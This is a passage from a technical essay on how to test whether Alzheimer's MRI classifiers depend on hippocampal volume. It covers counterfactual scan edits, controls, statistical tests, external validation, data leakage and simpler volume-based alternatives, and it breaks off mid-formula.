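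Realistic changes can also make a feature that the model does use seem unimportant. One alternative that Hooker and Mentch recommend is drawing new values of a feature from those that fit the other features. In a linear model, a feature's importance is then proportional to the part of its variation that the other features can't predict. If two features follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of each one's variation is left, so each gets about a fifth of the importance it would have if they were independent, even with the same model weights. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge this effect. They also suggest retraining without the feature, but this tests a different network.

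As a compromise, Taufiq and colleagues propose changing the feature by itself but using the model's outputs only for inputs on the data manifold. This may not be very restrictive for hippocampal volume. Suppose that hippocampal and ventricular volume follow bell curves with a correlation of −0.6. Among people whose hippocampal volume is one standard deviation below average, about 23% still have ventricles no larger than average, so a scan edited to show this combination would be only slightly unusual. The share falls to about 12% at 1.6 standard deviations, the typical gap between patients and healthy people, and to about 1% at three.

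So an edit can be isolated and realistic only if it is moderate. The calculation is somewhat optimistic because it includes only one other feature, and keeping many correlated features unchanged at once would produce rarer combinations.

Hooker and Mentch suggest a similar limit for individual response curves. They draw a person's curve as a solid line only over values that are plausible given that person's other features. Averaging only the solid parts would be a mistake, because the people contributing to the average at 2,000 mm³ would have wider ventricles than those contributing at 4,000 mm³. The average curve could then slope even if the classifier used only the ventricles.

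### Two editors that fit the same data

We often can't tell from data alone what a particular person's scan would look like with a smaller hippocampus. Suppose the brightness of some tissue follows the same bell curve, centred on 0, in people with normal hippocampi and people with small ones. Editor A shrinks the hippocampus and leaves the brightness unchanged. Editor B shrinks the hippocampus and reverses the sign of the brightness, so a value of 1 becomes −1. Because the curve is symmetric, both editors turn the scans of people with normal hippocampi into a set with the same distribution as scans of people with small ones.

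A counterfactual is *identifiable* if every model that fits the data gives the same answer. The counterfactual here is not identifiable, and Monteiro and colleagues note that flexible generative models can't guarantee identifiability in general. Editor B would pass the checks for composition, reversibility, effectiveness and realism, and would fail the check for minimality only if someone measured the brightness.

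Extra assumptions can make the answer unique. In this example, it is enough to assume that people keep their rank, which rules out editor B because someone with brighter tissue than others before the change must also have brighter tissue afterwards. Vishnubhatla and colleagues explain that *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* extends this idea to images, but researchers have to impose the condition during training and can't add it to an existing model. The data still don't show that the assumption is true.

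This is a serious problem for predicting how a patient's brain will change, but less serious for testing a classifier. Editor A's scan is better for testing whether a classifier uses hippocampal volume because only the volume differs, even if the person's brain would never have looked like that.

### Changing the image or the disease

When a person loses hippocampal tissue, other things may change too. Monteiro and colleagues therefore distinguish between changing one attribute while holding the others fixed and changing one attribute while letting the others respond as they would in reality.

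Research on editing often treats an edit as correct when it also changes the features that the edited feature affects. Melistas and colleagues show photographs in which an editor made a bald man young but left him bald, as an example of failing to respect cause and effect. But that image is the right one for testing whether a classifier estimates age from baldness or from wrinkles.

The brain models in these studies contain similar links. In the causal graph that Vishnubhatla and colleagues use, a smaller brain leads to larger ventricles because they share a fixed space inside the skull. Shrinking the brain in this model would change the score of a classifier that uses only the ventricles if the ventricles were allowed to respond, but not if they were held fixed. Both results would be correct, but only the test with fixed ventricles shows whether the classifier uses brain volume.

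Even with everything else held fixed, something has to replace lost hippocampal tissue, so a tester should report what filled the space.

If the question is about a patient, such as how the disease score would change if a drug slowed the damage, the edited scan should also include the drug's effects on features other than hippocampal volume. Alzheimer's disease affects the cortex as well as the hippocampus, so a drug that slowed the whole disease would change more of the scan than one that protected only hippocampal cells. A generative model built for such questions changes other features by design, so anyone who uses it to test a classifier has to restore those features to their original values.

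## What a positive or negative result proves

Suppose a tester edits every scan to have the same hippocampal volume and the classifier becomes much less accurate. Kelly and colleagues point out that when a generative model makes the edits, it can be hard to tell whether the result reflects the classifier, the kind of images that model tends to produce, or artefacts of the editing. Only an effect that comes from the classifier is evidence that it uses the feature, so the tester needs controls for the generative model and the editing.

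### Controls for a fall in accuracy

Encoding and decoding the scans without editing them should reduce the network's performance only slightly. The hippocampus test in *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* met this condition, because performance fell by only half a percentage point.

Irrelevant edits of the same size should also reduce the network's performance only slightly, because a network may do badly on any heavily altered scan. The test only partly met this condition, because its edits to random features may have changed the images much less than the volume edit did.

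A stricter control would give each scan the volume of another person with the same diagnosis, by shuffling volumes separately among patients and healthy people. Volume would then remain just as informative about the diagnosis. If the groups differ by 1.6 standard deviations and 30% of the subjects are patients, the typical change in volume would be about 1.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.2 when every volume is set to the overall mean. A network that fails on large edits would therefore lose accuracy in both tests, while one that uses volume would lose much of its accuracy only when every volume is set to the mean.

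Finally, the tester should measure the off-target changes and show that they are too small to explain the loss of accuracy. The hippocampus test did not meet this condition, because the researchers did not report such changes. For example, if the volume edit made the hippocampi 5% longer, the tester could lengthen them by 5% without changing their volume and measure how much accuracy falls.

### Near-chance accuracy with a second feature in use

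Even if a test passes all these checks, a fall to chance doesn't show that the network used nothing else. Consider an invented network that uses hippocampal volume, *v*, and the thickness of the cortex, *u*. Both are on scales where 0 is the average over everyone in the dataset. The network's score is

*s* = −2*v* − *u*

and the label is "Alzheimer's" if *s* is above 2. Patients make up 20% of the dataset. Both features average −1.2 in patients and 0.3 in healthy people. Within each group they follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5.

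The average score is 3.6 for patients and −0.9 for healthy people, so a cutoff of 2 works well. If a tester now sets *v* to 0 in every scan, only −*u* is left. The averages become 1.2 and −0.3, which are both below the cutoff, and the network labels almost everyone healthy. But patients still have clearly higher scores than healthy people, as the AUC shows:

| Feature set to its mean | Balanced accuracy | AUC | Average change in patients' scores |
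|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.998 | 0 |
| Volume | 0.53 | 0.98 | −2.4 |
| Thickness | 0.83 | 0.98 | −1.2 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.6 |

Lowering the cutoff from 2 to 0.45 would bring balanced accuracy back up to 0.93 without restoring any information about volume, so the drop in balanced accuracy alone doesn't show that the network used almost nothing but volume.

The baseline matters for the same reason. Setting every volume to −0.775 instead of 0 would give a balanced accuracy of 0.93, and setting it to the patients' average of −1.2 would give 0.71. The AUC would be 0.98 each time. Trying several baselines is therefore a quick way to check whether a loss of accuracy comes mostly from a badly placed cutoff.

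AUC can also be misleading. In the table, removing either feature gives the same AUC, although volume has twice the weight. The changes in score do reflect the weights. An AUC of 0.5 after removing volume also wouldn't prove that the network used only volume. A network might give a high score only if the hippocampus is small *and* the cortex is thin. If every hippocampus were set to a normal size, no scan could get a high score, so the AUC would be 0.5 even though the network also uses the cortex.

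For the hippocampus test, the researchers reported no AUC or changes in score. Their baseline was probably closer to the healthy average than to the patients' average, so part of the fall in accuracy may be due to the cutoff. The networks may still have ranked patients above healthy people using the shape or brightness of the hippocampus. That would undermine the claim that they used little besides volume, but not the evidence that they used volume, since the invented network uses it too.

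### When removing a feature costs nothing

A network can also use a feature whose removal has no effect on accuracy. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains the general problem using an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would break it. If we tested the rocks by removing one at a time, the bottle would still break, and we would wrongly conclude that neither rock mattered.

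The paper is about components inside neural networks, but the same thing can happen with features of a scan. Suppose a network's disease score is 0.05 if a brain looks normal, 0.95 if it has either a small hippocampus or wide ventricles, and 0.9999 if it has both. If a patient has both signs, restoring only the hippocampus or only the ventricles lowers the score to 0.95, so the label stays the same. Restoring both lowers the score to 0.05.

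The most informative comparison is between the scan with only the ventricles restored and the scan with both the ventricles and the hippocampus restored. These differ only in the hippocampus, and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.05. If the network didn't use the hippocampus, the two scores would be equal. A large effect from restoring both doesn't by itself show that the network uses the hippocampus, because the ventricles could be responsible for all of it.

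This kind of redundancy is plausible in brain scans. Tinauer and colleagues found that the volume and shape of the brain's outline were enough for high accuracy, and those cues accompany hippocampal atrophy. But in the hippocampus test, the researchers removed only one feature at a time.

Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical, since ten features form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of any size. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, which would mean removing the feature with the largest effect, then the remaining feature with the largest effect, and so on. But if two features are perfectly redundant, removing either one alone at the first step has no effect. For Alzheimer's disease, a tester can at least begin with features known to change together, such as the hippocampus, the ventricles and the cortex.

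Mueller also recommends adding a feature where it is absent, as well as removing it where it is present. Shrinking the hippocampus in a healthy person's scan would raise the invented network's score from 0.05 to 0.95, so a single edit would reveal that the network depends on hippocampal volume. Setting all volumes to a typical patient's value would also reveal this, but setting them to a healthy value would not, because that only restores patients' hippocampi.

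Mueller also acknowledges that nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in large language models, and that effects in networks are often additive, so each cause has some detectable effect. Even in the invented network, restoring the hippocampus alone clearly changes the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the disease score. It lowers them from about 9 to 3, and restoring the ventricles as well lowers them to −3. The two steps are equally large in log-odds, but the first lowers *p* by only about 0.05, because *p* can't exceed 1 and is close to 1 both before and after that step.

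### How large an effect counts

A neural network always gives the same output for the same scan, so if an edit changed only the feature, a single changed output would prove that the network uses that feature. But nearly every change to a scan alters the output at least slightly, so researchers usually need a threshold for how large an effect must be to matter.

In the collapse tests, the researchers judged that the networks did not depend on an ellipse's vertical position, although accuracy was 3.6 points lower than for random features (0.750 compared with 0.786). They judged that the cell-nucleus networks did use hue, for which the gap was 4.2 points.

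These decisions are consistent with a single threshold, although the paper doesn't state one. The gap for hue was about four times the typical variation between folds, and the gap for vertical position was nearly twice that variation. A threshold of three times the variation would reproduce both decisions, while a threshold of one and a half times would also count vertical position as used.

The networks did worse on images with equal vertical positions than on the average set with an equal random feature, and random variation in the test images can't explain the gap. Each of the 10,000 ellipses was a test image once, so the gap of 3.6 points is 360 images, while the sampling error is only about 60. Even if no off-target change caused the loss, it is unclear whether the loss is big enough to call dependence.

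Statistical significance doesn't answer this question, as an experiment by Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, illustrates. They trained one network to distinguish cats from dogs on ordinary photographs, a second on dark cats and light dogs, and a third on light cats and dark dogs. They then took a photograph of a dog and used an image editor to darken its fur gradually, and did the same with the background. Their score is the average size of the change in output from one step of the edit to the next:

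| Network | Darker fur | Changed the label? | Darker background | Changed the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
| Dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

All six effects were significant at the 0.01 level, including a change of only 0.00006 per step. The significance test compared the outputs in their actual order with 10,000 random orderings. Gradual edits tend to change a network's output gradually, so even a tiny response can differ clearly from a random ordering. A significant result therefore shows that the response is systematic, but it doesn't show that the response is important.

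The score doesn't perfectly measure importance either. The ordinary network's score for fur was about 90% of the other two networks' scores, yet its label never changed. A small difference in score can change the label if the output is near the cutoff.

Mueller criticises a related practice, in which researchers measure the continuous effects of a network's internal components and then use an arbitrary threshold to sort the components into causes and non-causes. For hippocampal volume, a tester could state in advance how large an effect would matter, such as a change of 0.05 in the disease score when the hippocampus shrinks by 10%. Reporting the estimated effect with its uncertainty would also let readers apply their own threshold.

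### Randomisation tests of a fixed network

Formal tests replace the informal comparison with a null hypothesis, a precise statement that the feature doesn't matter. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, explain why it is uninformative to reject the obvious null hypothesis, that the output is independent of the feature once all the other inputs are known. The network calculates its output exactly from all the inputs, so changing any one of them will usually change the output at least slightly, which makes this null hypothesis false in practically every case.

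Instead, they compare the actual output with the outputs after replacing the feature with random draws from a chosen distribution. The null hypothesis is that the actual output is no more extreme than such replacements would typically produce. It concerns a fixed network and a single input. For hippocampal volume, their *interpretability randomisation test* would work like this:

1. Record the network's disease score for a patient's scan.
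2. Draw a replacement volume, edit the scan to have it, and record the new score.
3. Repeat step 2 *K* times.
4. Count the edited scans with a score at least as high as the original, add 1, and divide by *K* + 1. The result is the p-value.

If 2 out of 99 edited scans score at least as high as the original, the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03.

The result depends on where the replacement volumes come from. Suppose a network's score rises steadily as the hippocampus shrinks, and a patient's volume is 1.6 standard deviations below the healthy average. About 5% of healthy people have a volume that small, so drawing replacements from healthy people in general would give a p-value of about 0.05.

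Suppose the patient's ventricles are also 1.6 standard deviations larger than average, and the tester draws only hippocampal volumes that fit such ventricles. If the two measurements have a correlation of −0.6, about 21% of the replacements will be at least as small as the patient's own volume, so the p-value rises to about 0.2 even though the network and the scan are the same. Someone with an average hippocampus would get a p-value of around 0.5 no matter how strongly the network used volume. A high p-value therefore means that this person's volume did not push the score unusually high, and the network may still use volume.

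The same arithmetic applies to the ten random features in the collapse test. If removing the real feature reduced accuracy more than removing any of the ten, the p-value would be 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 19 random features. Even then, the p-value would be meaningful only if the random edits were comparable to the real one.

Generating many edited scans is slow, so Burns and colleagues also propose a test that needs only one edit per feature. It subtracts the output for the edited input from the output for the original. If a feature doesn't matter, positive and negative differences should be equally likely, so the number of large negative differences indicates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. With 40 differences above 0.1 and 3 below −0.1, the estimated share of false findings among the 40 is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%.

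In simulations with correlated features, the randomisation test found 72% of the features that mattered to a neural network, and 13% of its findings were false. It found none of the features that mattered to a second model, in which a feature counted only if its partner was also extreme. So a formal test, like a simple collapse, can miss features that work in combination.

Poor edits also lead to false findings. When Burns and colleagues replaced part of an airship in a photograph, an image classifier's probability for "airship" fell from 0.970 to 0.052. When they replaced an arbitrary patch of sky instead, the probability fell to 0.811, and the test marked that patch as important too, probably because the replacement sky looked unrealistic. A p-value accounts for randomness in the generative model's samples, but it doesn't correct for unrealistic samples.

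### Population tests and tests of the data

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) proposes three null hypotheses for a fixed network. The user lists concepts, and the method uses the network's internal values to compute how much of each concept is in an image, so it needs access to those values.

The simplest null hypothesis is that a concept and the network's output are independent across a population. For hippocampal volume, this is false even if the network responds only to the ventricles, because hippocampal volume correlates with ventricular size. A second null hypothesis is that the concept and the output are independent given the other listed concepts. If ventricular size is listed and measured well, this hypothesis is true for the ventricle-only network and false for one that also uses hippocampal volume. If ventricular size is not listed, the hypothesis can be false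 for both networks, so rejecting it would not distinguish them.

The remaining null hypothesis concerns one image. The tester fixes the values of some concepts, randomly samples the network's other internal values so that they are consistent with those concepts, and records the outputs. The null hypothesis is that fixing one more concept would not change the distribution of the outputs. The result can depend on which concepts were already fixed. If they include a good substitute for hippocampal volume, fixing the volume as well may change the distribution very little.

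In *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner* (2022), Dai, Shen and Pan instead test the null hypothesis that the best possible classifier would do equally well without the feature. They train one network on the original data and another on data with the feature replaced by a constant, then compare the two networks' losses on new examples. They add a little random noise to the comparison because the usual formula for the p-value can otherwise fail when the null hypothesis is true.

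This null hypothesis is about the data, not a particular trained network. It may be true even when a network relies on the hippocampus, if another network could do equally well using the ventricles and cortex. The hippocampus could also contain useful information that a given network has failed to learn.

| Test | Null hypothesis for hippocampal volume | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | The score is no higher than replacement volumes would typically give | One network, one scan |
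| Teneggi and Sulam, simple | Volume and score are independent | One network, a population |
| Teneggi and Sulam, conditional | Volume adds no information about the score once the other concepts are known | One network, a population |
| Teneggi and Sulam, local | Fixing the volume as well doesn't change the distribution of scores | One network, one scan |
| Dai and colleagues | The best classifier does equally well without the volume | The data |

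The answer also depends on how one measures the classifier's performance. Suppose everyone in a group has an 80% chance of Alzheimer's disease, according to the rest of their scans. Hippocampal volume divides them into two halves, with chances of 90% and 70%. With or without the volume, the best label for everyone is "Alzheimer's", which is wrong for 20% of them. But the average −ln *p* loss falls from 0.50 to 0.47 when the classifier can use the volume. Dai and colleagues' null hypothesis would be true for classification errors and false for this loss.

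The approach can test several features together, which helps when each has a weak effect. In one simulation with 1,000 examples, three correlated features each had a small effect on the outcome. Two existing methods that test one feature at a time gave p-values between 0.045 and 0.84, while the joint test gave a p-value of 0.003.

### One network, one population and individual people

The result of a collapse test applies to the networks tested. The hippocampus experiment used five networks, whose balanced accuracy after the collapse had a mean of 0.530 and a standard deviation of 0.027. None of five values can be more than two standard deviations above their mean, so even the least affected network scored at most about 0.58. All five therefore lost most of their advantage over chance. But they had the same architecture and largely overlapping training data, so the result is weak evidence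 about other designs.

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues found much less agreement between networks trained on grey-matter maps. They compared how strongly the masks that changed the diagnosis covered each of 120 brain regions. The average similarity, where 1 means the same pattern, was 0.69 between networks trained on the same scans from different starting weights and 0.80 between masks for different patients from the same network. The regions that mattered therefore varied more between networks than between patients.

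A test result for one saved version of a network may not apply to a version with slightly more training, because a network's dependence on a feature can change during training. Penzel and Denzler trained networks to classify faces as young or old, and gradually turned the hair grey in a photograph of a young person. For a network called DenseNet, the effect of hair colour on the output rose and fell sharply from one pass through the training data to the next, even late in training. The network classified the unedited photograph correctly after every pass, so checking its accuracy on that photograph would not have revealed these changes.

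The result depends on the population as well as the network. In the invented example with volume and cortical thickness, the AUC was still 0.98 after volume was removed. If the same network ran on a population in which patients and healthy people had equally thick cortices, the AUC after removal would be 0.5, because thickness would no longer distinguish the two groups.

Patients in research datasets may also differ from ordinary patients. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note that ADNI recruited a very uniform group of patients whose main symptom is memory loss, so the dataset may be biased towards hippocampal atrophy. A network trained on it may rely more on the hippocampus than one trained on a wider range of patients.

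The result is also limited to the range of volumes tested. If a tester varies the volume between 2,500 and 3,500 mm³, the outputs don't show how the network would respond at 1,500 mm³, which some patients' hippocampi reach.

Even within the tested population and range, an average can hide differences between people. Penzel and Denzler warn that a feature that matters across a dataset may not matter for a particular image if something else hides or outweighs it. For example, a patient with extremely wide ventricles might get a disease score near 1 regardless of hippocampal size.

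The same edit can affect people differently even if the network applies the same formula to everyone. In the invented example, setting volume to its mean changes the label for about 87% of patients but only about 0.5% of healthy people. For someone whose volume is already average, the edit changes nothing, so it can't show whether the network would respond if that person's hippocampus shrank. Testing that requires editing the scan to a different volume. The result then depends on the quality of a few edits to one scan, and random editing errors may not average out as they would over hundreds of people.

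## What confirmed use leaves unsettled for patients

Suppose a tester has shown, with good edits and controls, that a classifier uses hippocampal volume. The classifier gives a 78-year-old woman with memory complaints a disease score of 0.80. Her doctor knows that larger hippocampi would have changed the score, but not whether they would have changed it by a sensible amount, whether the classifier allowed for her age, or whether it works on scans from her hospital.

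### A sensible response to volume

A response curve shows in which direction the classifier's score changes with volume, and by how much. A fall in accuracy after collapse doesn't show the direction. Whether the amount is right depends on how strongly volume predicts the disease. If volumes in people with and without the disease follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart, each standard deviation of shrinkage should raise the log-odds of disease by 1.6, which multiplies the odds by about 5.

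That is the right response for a classifier that uses only volume. Suppose it also uses ventricular size, which has the same effect size and a correlation of 0.6 with hippocampal shrinkage within each group. The two signs then partly overlap, and an increase of one standard deviation in either should raise the log-odds by only 1.0, multiplying the odds by 2.7. The right response to hippocampal volume therefore depends on what else the classifier uses, which a test of volume alone doesn't show.

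The score also depends on how common the disease was in the training data. If half of the training subjects had the disease but only one in ten people at the clinic does, a score of 0.80 should be about 0.31.

A classifier can rank people well and still give misleading probabilities. *AdaptAD* (Lepcha, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 597 people from ADNI to train a vision transformer, a network that divides images into patches and relates them to each other. The model sorted people into three groups: healthy, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. The researchers then froze it and tested it once on 988 people from OASIS-3. Its AUC, averaged over the three labels, was 0.745 on ADNI and 0.780 on OASIS-3, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 4.5 to 16.7 percentage points.

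Age is a separate problem, because twenty years of healthy ageing shrink the hippocampus by about as much as Alzheimer's disease typically does. A classifier that responds sensibly to volume but ignores age would therefore tend to give healthy 85-year-olds high scores. A tester can check this by plotting a response curve for each age group. If the classifier corrects for age, the curve for older people should be shifted towards smaller volumes.

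Lepcha and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.794 for people under 70 and 0.709 for those aged 80 or over. The disease is harder to distinguish from ageing in the oldest people anyway, so the lower AUC doesn't show that their network failed to correct for age.

Testing the correction for head size doesn't even require a generative model. If a tester enlarges a whole scan by 3% in every direction, the hippocampus and the head both gain about 9% in volume. A classifier that uses hippocampal volume relative to head size should give nearly the same score as before. (If preprocessing stretches every head to a standard size, it undoes the enlargement, so the tester would learn nothing.)

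### Scans from other hospitals

A classifier that uses hippocampal volume may also use shortcuts. Testing it on a different collection of scans can reveal some of them, because a shortcut that exists in only one collection stops helping in another. The test can miss a shortcut introduced by processing both collections with the same software, which might happen with skull-stripping.

Liu, Masurkar and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizable deep learning model for early Alzheimer's disease detection from structural MRIs*, trained a convolutional network on 1,939 ADNI scans from 463 people. For comparison, they trained a gradient boosting model, which adds the outputs of many small decision trees, on 138 regional volumes and cortical thicknesses from FreeSurfer.

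They tested both models on 90 other people from ADNI and on 1,522 people from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), a database to which American research centres contribute scans made with their own settings. These are the AUCs for distinguishing each group from the other two:

| Group | Network, ADNI | Network, NACC | Volumes and thicknesses, ADNI | Volumes and thicknesses, NACC |
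|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.876 | 0.851 | 0.845 | 0.808 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 0.626 | 0.625 | 0.570 | 0.579 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.810 |

For Alzheimer's disease, the network did equally well on both datasets, while the other model's score fell by 0.045. The paper describes the network's lead as statistically significant, but the confidence intervals it reports are implausibly narrow. The interval for the network's 0.892 on ADNI is 0.889 to 0.895, when a test set of that size would normally give an interval more than ten times as wide. The network's lead on ADNI could therefore be due to chance, but its lead of 0.08 on NACC is too large for that.

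Many other classifiers do worse on new data. *Diagnostic and prognostic multimodal prediction models in Alzheimer's disease* (2025), a review of models that combine several kinds of data, found a lower AUC on external data in eight of the eleven studies that tested this. *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Otapo, Khodabandelou and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.935 in internal validation and 0.763 on OASIS-3. The model used clinical data as well as scans, and removing the clinical data lowered its AUC by 0.272, so the scans may not be the main reason it did worse on OASIS-3.

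The classifier in *ConvNeXt–KAN* (2026), which sorts images into four stages of dementia, was 94.5% accurate on OASIS images but 61.6% accurate on 292 images from the data-sharing site Kaggle. *Small-Data Deep Learning for Alzheimer-Spectrum Classification from Structural MRI* (2026) found almost no change between internal and external data, with AUCs of 0.745 and 0.748. But the external set contained only 13 people with Alzheimer's disease, and the confidence interval runs from 0.628 to 0.872.

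Even a stable score is hard to interpret, because one dataset may be easier than another. All ten methods that Lepcha and colleagues compared did better on OASIS-3 than on ADNI, and the weakest scored 0.616 on ADNI and 0.753 on OASIS-3. Lepcha and colleagues attribute this to differences between the datasets, such as the large share of clearly healthy people in OASIS-3. *Higher-Order Domain Generalization in Magnetic Resonance-Based Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) also reports differences between scans from four collections, even after all the scans were processed in the same way. These differences were probably due to scanners, scanning protocols and the people scanned.

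A high internal score may also come from *data leakage*, where information about the test subjects reaches the model during training. The most obvious form is putting one person's scans in both the training and test sets. Otapo and colleagues list others, such as filling in missing values from later visits, or giving the model cognitive scores that doctors used to make the diagnosis. Lepcha and colleagues cite a systematic review by Wen and colleagues, which found that leakage had inflated many published accuracies and that carefully tested three-dimensional networks were not clearly better than simpler methods.

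*Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer’s disease detection* (2026) describes studies with accuracies of 99 to 100% on Kaggle and OASIS images. Most of these studies had no independent test.

Leakage could also distort a test of feature use. If a network has memorised individual brains, editing the hippocampus may lower its accuracy because the edited scan no longer matches the memorised one, even if the network never learned a general rule about volume. The tester therefore needs scans of people who were not in the training data. Preferably, some should come from the hospital that wants to use the classifier, because different scanner settings could change how strongly the network responds to volume.

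*Deep learning for Alzheimer's disease* (2025), another review, argues that good results on existing public datasets are not enough for clinical use and calls for prospective validation at several sites. One of its examples is a classifier trained on the first phase of ADNI and tested on the second. This is a useful test of how the classifier performs across different scanners, but ADNI's volunteers are not typical of memory clinic patients.

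### Training on disease-relevant regions

Some researchers try to make classifiers work better on scans from other sources by directing them towards parts of the brain that matter for the disease. In *Disease-driven domain generalization for neuroimaging-based assessment of Alzheimer’s disease*, Lteif, Sreerama and colleagues (2023) first trained an ordinary network on NACC scans. They used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to map which parts of the brain had contributed to its correct classifications, and averaged the maps for each diagnosis. They then trained a new network with a penalty for attending to areas that differed from those in the averaged maps.

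The table compares the accuracy of this guided network with that of the same design without guidance. The last column, worked out from the numbers of participants, shows the accuracy of giving everyone the dataset's most common label:

| Dataset | Without guidance | With guidance | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACC (used for training) | 64.3% | 66.5% | 54.3% |
| ADNI | 42.7% | 42.9% | 53.3% |
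| AIBL (Australia) | 66.1% | 73.4% | 72.6% |
| Framingham Heart Study | 48.1% | 49.1% | 69.7% |

Guidance helped noticeably in the Australian data and hardly at all in the other two external datasets. The last column is a slightly unfair comparison because the researchers trained the networks to give extra weight to the rarer diagnoses. Still, accuracies of 43% and 49% are far too low for clinical use.

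The "disease-relevant" regions came from the first network, not from medical knowledge. If that network had relied on a shortcut, the penalty would have encouraged the second one to rely on it too. Lteif and colleagues therefore compared the network's attention with brain tissue from 23 people who had died within a year of their scan. In the hippocampus, more attention correlated with more severe Alzheimer's pathology. This is reassuring, but the sample is small, and attention to the hippocampus doesn't show that the network uses hippocampal volume.

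### Other causes of a small hippocampus

Confirming that a classifier uses hippocampal volume is reassuring, but it also reveals a risk of false positives. Several other diseases shrink the hippocampus, so a classifier that relies mainly on hippocampal volume will probably give many people with those diseases a high score.

The usual test sets don't show how often this happens. Lteif and colleagues left out people with other dementias, mixed dementia, depression, stroke, brain tumours or severe head injury. This makes the comparison between patients and healthy people cleaner, but it also removes some of the people a doctor most needs to tell apart from Alzheimer's patients.

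The effect on a clinic could be large. In an invented group of 100 people, 40 have Alzheimer's disease, 20 have another dementia and 40 have neither. A classifier flags 85% of the Alzheimer's patients, 70% of those with another dementia and 15% of the rest. Of the 54 people it flags, 34, or 63%, have Alzheimer's disease. In a test that left out the other dementias, it would flag 40 people, and the same 34 would make up 85% of them.

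Liu, Masurkar and colleagues may have seen a sign of this problem. Among NACC participants with APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, their network was worse at recognising healthy people and people with mild cognitive impairment than the model based on volumes and thicknesses. One explanation they suggest is that NACC includes people in the early stages of Lewy body or vascular dementia, whom doctors may not yet be able to distinguish from people developing Alzheimer's disease.

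### Measuring the volume instead

A hospital could avoid some of these uncertainties by measuring the hippocampus and putting the result into a simple formula. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which the volume falls below what is normal for the person's age and head size. With the same bell curves as before, the log-odds of disease are

1.6*z* − 1.28 + ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))

where *q* is the share of people at the clinic who have the disease. If the woman's volume is 1.5 standard deviations below normal, her probability of disease is 75% when *q* is one half and 25% when *q* is one tenth. Anyone can read off how the result depends on volume, and a radiologist can check the outline of the hippocampus on the scan. The formula would still give a high probability to someone whose hippocampus had shrunk for another reason.

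How much accuracy this would cost is unclear. In the German, Australian and American samples that Dyrba and colleagues used, hippocampal volume alone did about as well as their network. In the study by Liu, Masurkar and colleagues, the network was clearly better on the external data. Lepcha and colleagues compared their network with a logistic regression on 132 FreeSurfer measurements. The p-values here are corrected for the number of comparisons:

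| Test | Network | FreeSurfer measurements | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.745 | 0.719 | 0.34 |
| OASIS-3, clinical diagnosis | 0.780 | 0.744 | 0.20 |
| OASIS-3, severity rating | 0.804 | 0.740 | below 0.001 |

The severity rating is the Clinical Dementia Rating, which measures how severely memory and thinking problems affect a person's life. The network had the higher AUC in all three tests, but the difference was significant only in the last one.

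These comparison models are harder to interpret than a formula with one volume. With 132 correlated measurements, a regression can give the hippocampus a small weight, or one with the wrong sign, because neighbouring regions contain much of the same information. In the gradient-boosting model, the left hippocampus was about ten times as important as any other region by the standard importance measure for such models, so that model may have behaved much like a classifier based on one volume.

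Any model of this kind depends on segmentation, the step that outlines each region. Of the 597 ADNI participants in the study by Lepcha and colleagues, 29% had no usable FreeSurfer result from within 180 days of the scan. Measurements can also vary by dataset. In healthy people, median regional volumes were typically about 5% smaller in OASIS-3 than in ADNI. A 5% drop in measured hippocampal volume would be about a fifth of the typical difference between patients and healthy people, and a fixed cutoff would then produce more false alarms.

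Defenders of networks reply that a network may find signs nobody has measured. Its better results on external data are some evidence for this, since shortcuts specific to the training data should not help there. But those results could also come from measuring familiar signs more reliably than FreeSurfer did.

Adding brain measurements to a network has given mixed results. When Liu, Masurkar and colleagues added volumes and thicknesses to their network's predictions, the AUC for mild cognitive impairment rose from 0.626 to 0.700 on ADNI and from 0.625 to 0.659 on NACC, so the network had missed some of the information in those measurements. Lepcha and colleagues found no improvement from adding FreeSurfer measurements, as one would expect if their network already extracted whatever was useful in them. Liu, Masurkar and colleagues also found that their network kept improving with more training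 data while the model based on volumes and thicknesses levelled off, so larger datasets may favour networks.

*LoV3D* (2026) describes a model that bases its reasoning on assessments of regional volumes. Without retraining, it classified 82.9% of the AIBL scans correctly, compared with 73.4% for the guided network of Lteif and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two studies didn't use the same set of scans, but it suggests that a model can use explicit volumes without losing much accuracy.

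### A classifier built from a model of the disease

Another option keeps the whole image but uses a model simple enough to inspect. Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2025), in *A lightweight generative model for interpretable subject-level prediction*, argue that networks trained only to predict a diagnosis are intrinsically hard to explain. Such networks respond to signs of the disease, but also to unrelated patterns that help them cancel out noise. The researchers start instead from a model of how the disease changes the image:

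*t* = *m* + *xw* + η

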